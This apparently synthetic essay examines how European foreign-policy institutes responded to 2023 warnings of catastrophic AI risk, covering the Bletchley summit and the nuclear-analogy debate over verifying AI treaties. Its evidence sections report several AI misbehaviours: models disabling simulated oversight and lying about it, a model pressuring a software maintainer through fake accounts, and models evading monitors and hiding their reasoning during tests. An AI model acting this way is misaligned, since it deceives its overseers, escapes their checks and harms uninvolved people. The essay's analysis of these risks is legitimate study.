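# How European foreign-policy institutes responded to warnings of catastrophic risk from advanced AI

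## The institutes, the extinction warning and the Bletchley summit

A foreign-policy institute is a research body that advises governments and the public on international affairs and security. Its researchers write reports and short commentaries, brief ministers and officials in private, and run conferences where diplomats and military officers can argue off the record. The main readers of the longer papers are civil servants and journalists, and this gives an institute some influence over which dangers a foreign or defence ministry treats as its responsibility.

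In 2023, AI researchers, the heads of the leading AI companies and the British government warned that the most capable AI systems might cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. Europe's institutes had written about AI before, but mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and the contest between America and China over microchips.

Five institutes matter most here, and three of them are in London. Chatham House (the Royal Institute of International Affairs) dates from 1920 and covers nearly everything a foreign ministry does, from regional politics to trade and international law. Members, companies, foundations and governments fund it, and diplomats and business people make up much of its audience. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) began in 1958 by studying nuclear deterrence. Defence ministries and armed forces use *The Military Balance*, its yearly count of the world's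 militaries. Its money comes from publications, conferences, and government and corporate sponsors. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), which the Duke of Wellington founded in 1831, is in Whitehall, near the ministries. It writes about defence, terrorism and financial crime for soldiers, police and intelligence officials, and gets most of its money from research grants and contracts.

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) opened in 2007 and has its head office in Berlin and other offices in several European capitals. Foundations are its largest source of money. It writes for EU governments and argues for a stronger common foreign policy. In technology, this has meant arguing for technological sovereignty, the ability of a state or the EU to develop, obtain and govern key technologies without depending on others. The Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), also in Berlin,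 advises the German parliament and federal government on foreign and security policy. The federal budget covers most of its costs.

All five institutes leave responsibility for a paper with its author. ECFR says it takes no collective positions, and Chatham House says it has no opinions of its own. "Chatham House thinks" nearly always means that someone Chatham House published thinks so, and the phrase is badly misleading when that person does not work there.

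### The letter and the sentence

The warning of 2023 reached the public in two texts. The first was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not agree to it quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. In the same paragraph, the signatories asked whether machines should flood the news with untruth and automate away every job, and whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no leading lab paused.

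Two months later, a second American non-profit issued a statement that left out nearly all of that. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), of 30 May, presented a single sentence, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists a few signatories who had spent their careers on weapons policy, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore, head of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute.

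The Center deliberately kept the sentence short. It explained that people found it hard to voice worry about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement could show them how many others shared that worry. The statement did show this, but it was a weak basis for policy because it neither explained how a chatbot could lead to extinction nor proposed a remedy. A foreign-policy analyst who took it seriously had to supply both.

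### Kinds of danger and degrees of harm

In October 2023, the UK government published a discussion paper for the coming summit. *Frontier AI* sorted the dangers into three groups. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Wider social harm includes biased decisions, lost jobs and a public that no longer knows which news to trust, and it can happen even when nobody intends harm and people remain in control of the AI.

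Loss of control was the least familiar of these to people who study states and armies, and the officials described two routes to it. People might hand over one decision after another because the systems are cheaper or better than human staff and because competitors are doing the same, until taking control back would mean greater losses than anyone will accept. Or AI systems might themselves act to gain influence and reduce human oversight. The first route can make the second easier, since a system that already runs a great deal has less influence left to gain. The officials reported that experts disagreed about the likelihood. Many thought it very low, and some called the subject a distraction from present harms, while many others feared a permanent and catastrophic loss of control. The government added a notice that the paper was not its policy.

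The severity of an outcome is separate from its cause. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems, short of extinction. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Misuse of AI to engineer a pandemic could be catastrophic or worse, while a loss of control over AI might in principle do no more than ruin a power grid. People can easily confuse severity with cause and assume that existential risk comes only from rogue machines or that misuse is always manageable.

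Two more terms are common in this literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary, and how near AGI seems often depends on which definition an author uses. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Two days at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, called the first international summit on AI safety for 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the event, set its scope as frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and a few specialised systems that might be just as dangerous. The government focused on two risks from these systems, misuse and loss of control. It left misinformation, discrimination and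 mass automation to bodies already working on them, such as the Council of Europe and the OECD.

Critics disliked both the term "frontier" and the decision to focus on frontier models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, had already dismissed "frontier model" in July as an undefinable "moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. He was right that the term's meaning shifts, but this also makes it useful, since any list of named models would have been out of date within months. His complaint about existing models is harder to answer, because a government that focuses on frontier models has less attention for existing ones.

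The government had planned for about 100 participants, and roughly 150 came. Ministers from 28 countries attended, including China and the United States, along with the EU and most of the large AI companies. The UK government's list of confirmed organisations, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 entries for academia and civil society. The list includes both non-profits behind the year's open statements and three American bodies that work on foreign policy or security: the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and the RAND Corporation. Chatham House, IISS, ECFR, SWP and RUSI are not on the list.

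A guest list is weak evidence of what anyone thought, since a small summit leaves out many people with relevant views. But the government had said it wanted participants who had "already done thinking in this area", and it apparently did not look for them in Europe's foreign-policy institutes. The official partners for the preparatory events were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, and included none of the five institutes. Chatham House commented on the summit from outside.

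The summit's agenda may explain part of this. Military AI was the natural way into the topic for a defence institute, but the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records it as a risk that participants noted without making it their main subject on either day.

### What the governments agreed, and what they said about extinction

The countries present, including the United States and China, agreed a joint text on the first day, and the UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which covers both misuse and loss of control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not mention extinction.

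The chairs of the day's roundtables went further. The UK government, as host, collected their notes in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) and stated that they were not government policy. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session on loss of control. Her group found that current models posed no existential risk, since they needed human prompting, generally failed at long plans and could do little in the physical world. The group thought it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI might pose an existential threat through misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend), misuse or inadequate control.

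People with opposite views can both quote this careful wording. Sceptics can cite the finding about current models, while those more worried can point out that ministers do not normally say they lack the evidence to rule out extinction. Teo's group also concluded that greater restrictions on, "or potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development" might be suitable in the near term. This conclusion, which the final declaration lacks, put a much weaker form of the March letter's demand into an official document.

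Participants in another roundtable, on AI in society and chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, called the known risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They were using "existential" to describe a threat to political values and rights rather than to human life, so a report that Bletchley discussed "existential threats" is ambiguous unless it specifies the roundtable.

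On the second day, some of the governments and companies agreed that states should help test the next generation of models before release. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) puts the number of countries involved at 11. All the governments present backed a scientific review of AI risk under Bengio, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The tougher ideas that stayed on the list for later summits included presuming a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

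### The AI Safety Institute

Britain itself set up a new public body, the AI Safety Institute. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, admitted that the existence of some AI risks was contentious, then quoted I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test how useful advanced models were to attackers, how they affected society, how strong their safeguards were, and whether they showed signs of loss of control, such as the ability to deceive human operators, copy themselves or adapt when people try to intervene. It was not a regulator, and it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's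 decision to release one.

The AI Security Institute grew quickly. In its May 2024 report, its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled that the technology ministry had employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. A year later he had more than 30. His advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. Senior British security officials were therefore advising on the subject within months of the summit, regardless of what the research institutes were writing.

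### From Bletchley to Geneva

- **21–22 May 2024, Seoul.** Britain and South Korea were joint hosts, and governments agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed safety commitments that included publishing how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports. Ten countries and the EU joined the leaders' text, the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024); China was not among them.
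- **10–11 February 2025, Paris.** France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement.
- **14 February 2025, Munich.** Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- **19 February 2026, New Delhi.** India's AI Impact Summit produced a declaration with 92 endorsers. It was the first of the series in the Global South, as Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted.
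- **22 July 2026, London.** The government moved the AI Security Institute into the Cabinet Office and broke up its former ministry, a change set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.
- **21–22 June 2027, Geneva.** Switzerland will host the fifth summit, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

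The institute kept loss of control in its work after changing its name in 2025, though ministers advertised it less. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, partly suggests a retreat from this work. Its examples are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, all threats from criminals or hostile states. The institute would also drop wider social issues such as bias and freedom of speech. But Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, said in the same release that the institute's work would not change. On 24 February 2025 the government told Parliament that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

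The summits changed more than the institute did. The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers access, skills, energy and growth. Its strongest statement on danger is that understanding "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important. It does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. About three times as many governments endorsed it as endorsed the Bletchley declaration, but they agreed to much less about risk.

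### Adoption, restatement, criticism, silence

An institute faced with the warning could do one of four things.

- Adoption: its author accepts catastrophic or existential risk from AI as a serious policy problem in its own right.
- Restatement: the author takes up the concern but recasts it as a familiar question, such as diplomacy, cyber security or great-power rivalry.
- Criticism: the author argues that the concern is unfounded, exaggerated or a distraction.
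- Silence: a documented search turns up no published response.

Each label describes a text rather than an institute, so one institute can receive several in a single year. A text can also receive two if, for example, its author adopts the warning about AI-assisted bioweapons but dismisses the one about loss of control. Restatement is the hardest label to judge, because treating AI risk as a problem of diplomacy may be evasion or a diplomat's useful contribution. The test is whether the paper still addresses the original danger at the end. Silence also needs to be interpreted with caution, because institutes do much of their work in private briefings that a search of their websites will not find.

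To place a text, it helps to ask who wrote it, which risks the author accepted, what remedy they proposed and what they left out.

The question of authorship comes first because it determines how much the rest can show about an institute. When a staff researcher writes a long paper, the institute has usually paid for months of work, colleagues and often outside reviewers have read the drafts, and the researcher goes on to brief officials under the institute's name. A guest article, written by someone the institute does not employ, takes an editor a few days. The editor may want it because nobody on the staff knows the subject, or because it will start an argument. Two guests can contradict each other on the same website without anyone on the staff having changed their mind. A guest article therefore shows only that an editor thought the argument worth publishing.

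A staff paper is better evidence of an institute's priorities, though it is still not the institute's official position. A foundation worried about AI may have paid for research the institute would not otherwise have started, so it is worth checking who funded the paper before drawing conclusions about those priorities.

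## The dispute over comparing AI with nuclear weapons

The extinction statement of May 2023 listed AI alongside nuclear war as a risk. Within a month, Afina and Lewis (2023), two arms-control specialists at Chatham House, objected to the comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They were replying to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who had both suggested an international agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

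The IAEA was founded in 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. It promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects power plants and research reactors to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to a military programme. Afina and Lewis admired its record, except in Iraq in the late 1980s and in North Korea, but thought its methods would not work for AI.

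Patricia Lewis, a nuclear physicist by training, directed Chatham House's international security programme. Yasmin Afina also worked there and later moved to the UN's disarmament research institute. They wrote the comment as Chatham House staff, though it was only a four-minute read. By 2026 Chatham House was publishing a plan for an AI crisis.

Critics of the comparison argued that the nuclear danger was known and measurable, while nobody had comparable evidence about AI. They also argued that fear of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms that were already happening, and that software lacks the rare physical materials that make nuclear inspection possible.

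Most of Afina and Lewis's argument is about how dangerous AI is, while their point about materials is about what an inspector could find. One claim can be true while the other is false. If AI could kill millions of people and inspectors could not trace it, the world would have a worse problem than nuclear weapons. Inspectors might also be able to count every advanced chip even if AI never threatened anyone. Only the claim about inspection is needed to support the comment's title. But Afina and Lewis did not separate the two claims, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that AI must be less dangerous than nuclear weapons because the IAEA model does not suit it.

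### What people knew about the bomb

Afina and Lewis wrote that nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early in their development. Hiroshima and Nagasaki proved that one bomb could destroy a city, but nobody in 1945 had data to show that nuclear weapons could cause extinction. The argument that nuclear war might end civilisation rests largely on climate models, dating from the 1980s onwards, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun. The models are serious science, but nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so the existential part of nuclear risk is hypothetical, which is much the same objection that Afina and Lewis raised about AI. They also cited calculations that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation. That figure is doubtful, since models of a war on roughly that scale have generally predicted mass famine rather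 than an uninhabitable planet.

The years before Hiroshima also pose a problem for those who want hard evidence before acting on warnings about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them examine the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret and tried to alert politicians. He had limited success, but he was right about the danger, and a politician who insisted on hard evidence would have had to wait for it until the summer of 1945.

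Szilárd could describe a physical mechanism, the chain reaction, and physicists could measure its parts. People worried about AI have nothing comparable, and no equation turns a model's test scores into a probability of losing control of it. Afina and Lewis were right that scientists understood the nuclear danger better, but they overstated how much of it anyone had measured.

### The evidence on AI, then and now

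The comment's best-known line is that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. As a claim about extinction, this was fair in June 2023. GPT-4 was three months old, the British government had not yet set up its testing institute, and the public case that AI could cause extinction consisted mostly of reasoning about systems that did not exist.

Afina and Lewis's use of the word "catastrophic" is harder to defend. In the same passage, they warned that over-dependence on AI could make critical national infrastructure seriously vulnerable, then added that this would not be catastrophic "for the species". That may be true, but they wrote as if ruling out extinction also ruled out lesser disasters that would be catastrophic by any ordinary standard, such as a long failure of a country's power and water supply.

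The evidence on misuse has grown a great deal since. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, covers research published before December 2025. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a computer intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that an AI had carried out from start to finish, and could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

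The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. This does not show that they would, and a novice still needs equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. The most informative experiments might break the law, so researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A pandemic made with AI's help can still fairly be called hypothetical, although AI-assisted hacking is already happening.

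Loss of control is the hardest case to judge. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. In late 2025 they concluded that current systems lacked the ability. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, still lost track of long jobs and often could not get past unexpected obstacles. But the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some of the experts whose work they reviewed thought extinction plausible, while others expected that AI would never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

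Part of this verdict was soon out of date. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills when some of them began acting against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, described in the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt did no real-world harm. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing by October. Nobody had staged the incident, whereas sceptics could reasonably say that researchers had staged the earlier experiments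 to provoke bad behaviour.

Results on oversight followed in December. A common safeguard for an AI agent is a monitor, often a second AI model, that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and blocks anything harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible across the institute's pre-release tests and found that many were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what the reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the testers had asked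 for the escape, this is evidence of the models' ability but little evidence of their inclination.

None of this is hard evidence that AI will cause extinction, and no experiment could provide that short of the event itself. Anyone who demands proof of the final outcome, as security analysts tend to, will never get it in time. But researchers can study each of the three conditions separately, and the evidence on all of them is more worrying than it was in 2023. Agents are more capable, at least one has gone well beyond its limits outside a staged experiment, and companies now deploy them widely on long tasks.

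Afina and Lewis themselves offered a better standard when they conceded that existential concerns "do need to be considered, carefully step-by-step", as researchers gather and analyse the evidence. By that standard, a reader in late 2026 ought to be considerably more concerned than they were. Afina and Lewis also warned that moving too fast to control AI could do harm, but they did not mention the risk of moving too slowly. Both risks are part of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

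### Whether the fear distracts

Afina and Lewis complained that hypothetical dangers were "derailing public attention" from ethical and legal harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Those harms were real, but the pair gave no evidence that public attention was being drawn away from them.

Some public bodies set aside other harms when they took up catastrophic risk, which appears to support Afina and Lewis. The British government left discrimination outside the scope of the Bletchley summit, and in 2025 its AI Security Institute stopped working on bias. The first *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and Bengio and colleagues cut all four from the second to concentrate on risks at the frontier. The change to the report is weaker evidence, because they made it partly to avoid duplicating the UN's new Independent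 International Scientific Panel on AI, which covers the wider harms. If the panel takes up the dropped subjects, the work will have been divided between the two groups, but it is too early to tell how well the panel will do its share.

Even if warnings of catastrophe distract from other dangers, that does not show how likely a catastrophe is, because a real danger can take attention from other real dangers. The remedies also overlap. Afina and Lewis wanted audits and thorough risk assessments before companies released AI products, and an audit for unfair lending decisions could include tests of whether a product helps users with weapons.

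### Chips in place of uranium

The comment's strongest argument is about materials. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which have such distinctive signatures that a routine inspection can detect tiny traces and expose a secret programme. Governments can therefore control who is able to build a weapon by controlling these materials. But Afina and Lewis wrote that AI is "essentially software-based" and would be difficult or impossible to contain, with developers giving away more and more of their models.

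They noticed that training could take supercomputers and heavy investment, but set this aside because AI's applications were so widespread. This was a mistake, because a technology can be easy to use and very hard to make. Most French households use nuclear electricity, for example, but this does not help them enrich uranium. Two months earlier, in one of the works that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker had argued that inspectors could verify AI treaties about as well as nuclear ones if they concentrated on hardware.

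Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and very few companies can supply the chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) supports Afina and Lewis's position but also describes the supply chain. NVIDIA dominates chip design. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

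*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates two checks by inspectors as highly feasible within a year: counting the chips in a data centre and matching them against unique identifiers. Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the building, a method American and Soviet negotiators worked out for the START arms treaty, might take up to two years to become feasible.

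By counting chips, an inspector can find out who is able to train a dangerous model, but not whether they are doing so. Uranium for a bomb is more highly enriched than uranium for a power station, so an inspector can measure the difference. But according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), no physical traces distinguish permitted from prohibited computing inside a data centre. One way around this, proposed in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that a data centre could run existing models but not train large new ones. Researchers have also suggested building controls into the chips themselves, which would take much more engineering.

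A second difficulty is that the bottleneck may not last. Each year developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists further ways around a limit on training. A company can let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. It can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the computing power used to train the original. Developers might also spread training across many sites too small for regulators to notice, which is the main subject of *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Smugglers have also moved large numbers of restricted NVIDIA chips into China.

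*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers partial answers. Training a leading model across many home computers will probably never be practical, so inspectors could still concentrate on data centres. Greater efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips, which could use their lead to build defences before others catch up. This is plausible for a while, but it depends on those companies choosing to use their lead for defence, which nobody can guarantee.

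Open models are a more serious difficulty for the nuclear comparison. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall them. Anyone who downloads the model can also make as many copies as they like, which a thief cannot do with stolen plutonium. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

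Chips are a physical bottleneck, but a narrower and shorter-lived one than uranium. Controlling them lets governments restrict the training of the largest new models, which matters most for the risk of losing control of AI. It does very little to stop people from misusing a model that is already public, and if open models stay only months behind the leading ones, controlling chips without also controlling publication gains only months.

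The December monitoring results suggest that AI is even harder to inspect. For a few years AI left something like a trace, because models wrote out much of their reasoning in plain words that a monitor could read, but that trace is now fading. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested and can produce different outputs under test. Uranium does not change when it is being inspected. This evidence therefore strengthens Afina and Lewis's claim about inspection, even though it has weakened their claim about risk.

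Some of the obstacles are legal rather than physical. IAEA inspectors can enter a reactor because governments signed agreements to let them in. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AI Security Institute cannot make companies share their models and relies on goodwill. Nuclear monitoring did not begin with full access either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet leaders long refused on-site inspections, so the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and ordinary intelligence work. Afina and Lewis compared AI with the IAEA at its most developed, which is a hard standard to apply to an AI equivalent that does not yet exist.

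### Drug regulators and a climate panel

Afina and Lewis recommended a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration rather than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Companies would release AI products in stages, with audits and an assessment of direct and indirect effects. They also pointed to the EU's reference laboratory for genetically modified food and to national rules on human gene editing. Internationally, they wanted a scientific body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. It could be new or extend the work of an existing agency such as the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises the world's rules on radio.

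The drug-regulator idea has held up well. American officials, though improvising, have shown that a government can hold back a model. In June 2026 the American government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, then released it publicly after testing with the Commerce Department.

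Some company leaders now ask for something similar. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency, like America's aviation regulator, that could block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory.

But a drug regulator acts mainly before a product goes on sale, and an AI model can cause trouble earlier, as Mythos 5 did during a safety test. A thief could also take a model from a company's servers before it reached a regulator. National regulators also have limited reach. The FDA can keep a foreign drug out of American pharmacies, but no American agency can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights. Preventing that would require an international agreement and someone to check compliance, which Afina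 and Lewis thought nobody could do.

The climate-style panel that Afina and Lewis proposed now more or less exists in two versions. One is the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the other is the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations. Such bodies can carry out the step-by-step study that the pair asked for, but they cannot act on the results. The biggest gap in the comment is the lack of an account of what governments should do together if the study shows that the danger is real.

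### Replies from London and Helsinki

Two weeks after Bletchley, the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based group of past and present European politicians, diplomats and military officers, published a guest article that took the opposite view. In *Existential threats beyond the bomb*, Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest (2023) treated nuclear weapons as the first man-made global catastrophic threat and asked what might follow them. None of the three gave the ELN as their employer. Konrad Seifert co-led the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, Emil Iftekhar researched epidemics at Germany's public-health institute and a World Health Organization centre, and Arthur Duforest was a disarmament consultant.

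Like Afina and Lewis, Seifert and colleagues stressed that AI spreads much more easily than nuclear technology. Afina and Lewis concluded that this made the nuclear comparison misleading, while Seifert and colleagues concluded that it made the danger worse, because small groups or even individuals might gain destructive power that only governments used to have. Both conclusions can be right, since the Chatham House argument concerns remedies and the ELN argument concerns the threat.

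Seifert and colleagues' main example was the benchtop DNA synthesiser, a machine that lets a laboratory print its own DNA without ordering from a company that screens its customers. Combined with AI models and robots, they argued, the machines could help less skilled people engineer a pandemic worse than COVID-19. They wanted governments to track key materials in the supply chain "like tracing uranium production", make developers legally liable, and require companies and funders to spend a third of their resources on safety research. The uranium comparison suits the synthesisers, since a seller can check who buys a machine. It fits AI models less well, for the reasons Afina and Lewis gave. Seifert and colleagues adopted the warning about misuse but offered little evidence of how much AI adds to the biological threat. They said almost nothing about loss of control.

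In January 2024, the Finnish Institute of International Affairs published *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* by Eoin McNamara, then a postdoctoral researcher at the institute. McNamara concluded that whether the nuclear comparison offers "transferable lessons or false equivalence", as his subtitle puts it, depends on which part of nuclear history one draws on. He cited Afina and Lewis as the sceptical side of the argument. EU research money paid for the project.

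McNamara thought the debate was sometimes too narrow because much of it began with arms races. He wanted more attention to how Cold War rivals had managed a shared danger. One of his suggestions was Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, a Cold War idea in which one power makes a voluntary concession, keeps to it, and presses its rivals to respond in kind. He thought the EU was the most likely to go first, because it cared less about military advantage and was behind in AI anyway.

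The paper's case for offering European restraint as a concession is weak, because America and China would gain little from it in a race that Europe was already losing. McNamara was more persuasive about stigma. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and put into effect, and it helped make acquiring nuclear weapons shameful for most governments. He admitted that shame alone would not hold back a technology that others can easily copy, and proposed adding licences and tracking AI chips, much as governments track weapons-grade uranium. He never settled which kinds of AI development should carry the stigma, but suggested starting with narrow military uses such as targeted killing. He called the possible loss of human control the "most ominous" risk but extinction "distant", and by the end he had largely recast the warning as a problem of great-power rivalry.

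The ELN returned to the subject in April 2025 with *From nuclear stability to AI safety*. In it, Jones (2025) accepted most of the Chatham House case, agreeing that governments do not control AI as they control nuclear weapons, that there are no reliable tools to verify compliance, and that AI is harder to contain. He still concluded that nuclear experts should get involved. They could teach AI developers about catastrophic nuclear risks, help companies improve their voluntary safety policies, and invite company staff to unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. They also know how exporting countries coordinate controls on sensitive goods.

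Afina and Lewis's objections do not undermine this argument, because people who have spent years negotiating with hostile governments can be useful even if nobody can inspect software. The argument does serve the professional interests of nuclear experts to some extent. Andrew Jones also tended to think about AI in terms of his own field. When he mentioned loss of control, his example was AI causing the unintentional use of nuclear weapons, which is only a small part of what the signatories of 2023 feared.

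Hatz's review explains why the two sides often argue about different things. Critics often object to using the IAEA as a blueprint for governing AI, and some of the works she reviewed also advise against copying any single existing institution. She found that researchers also use nuclear history to describe rivalry and deterrence, to identify policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to resemble uranium. Afina and Lewis used the comparison themselves when they explained why an agency that worked for reactors would fail for software.

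Her conclusion that the comparison is useful deserves somewhat less weight because she selected works that set out to learn from the nuclear case and left out those that discussed the comparison without closely examining a nuclear example or theory. Most of the writers in her sample had therefore already decided that the comparison was worthwhile.

The most useful lesson in Hatz's review may come from the failure of the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946 and which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. In July 2026 Altman renewed his call for an agency like the IAEA, arguing that the IAEA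 had functioned even while Washington and Moscow were building up their arsenals (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is true, but the United States would lead the forum he proposed, and the Chinese government has good reason to see it as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Four days later, Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, called for a global agency instead, arguing that AI was too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states.

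## Chatham House and the Bletchley summit

Afina and Lewis had approached AI as arms-control specialists. Much of Chatham House's work on the Bletchley summit in autumn 2023 came from a different team, the UK in the World Programme, which studies Britain's role abroad. According to her Chatham House profile, its director, Olivia O'Sullivan, had spent more than a decade in the British government working on foreign policy and international development.

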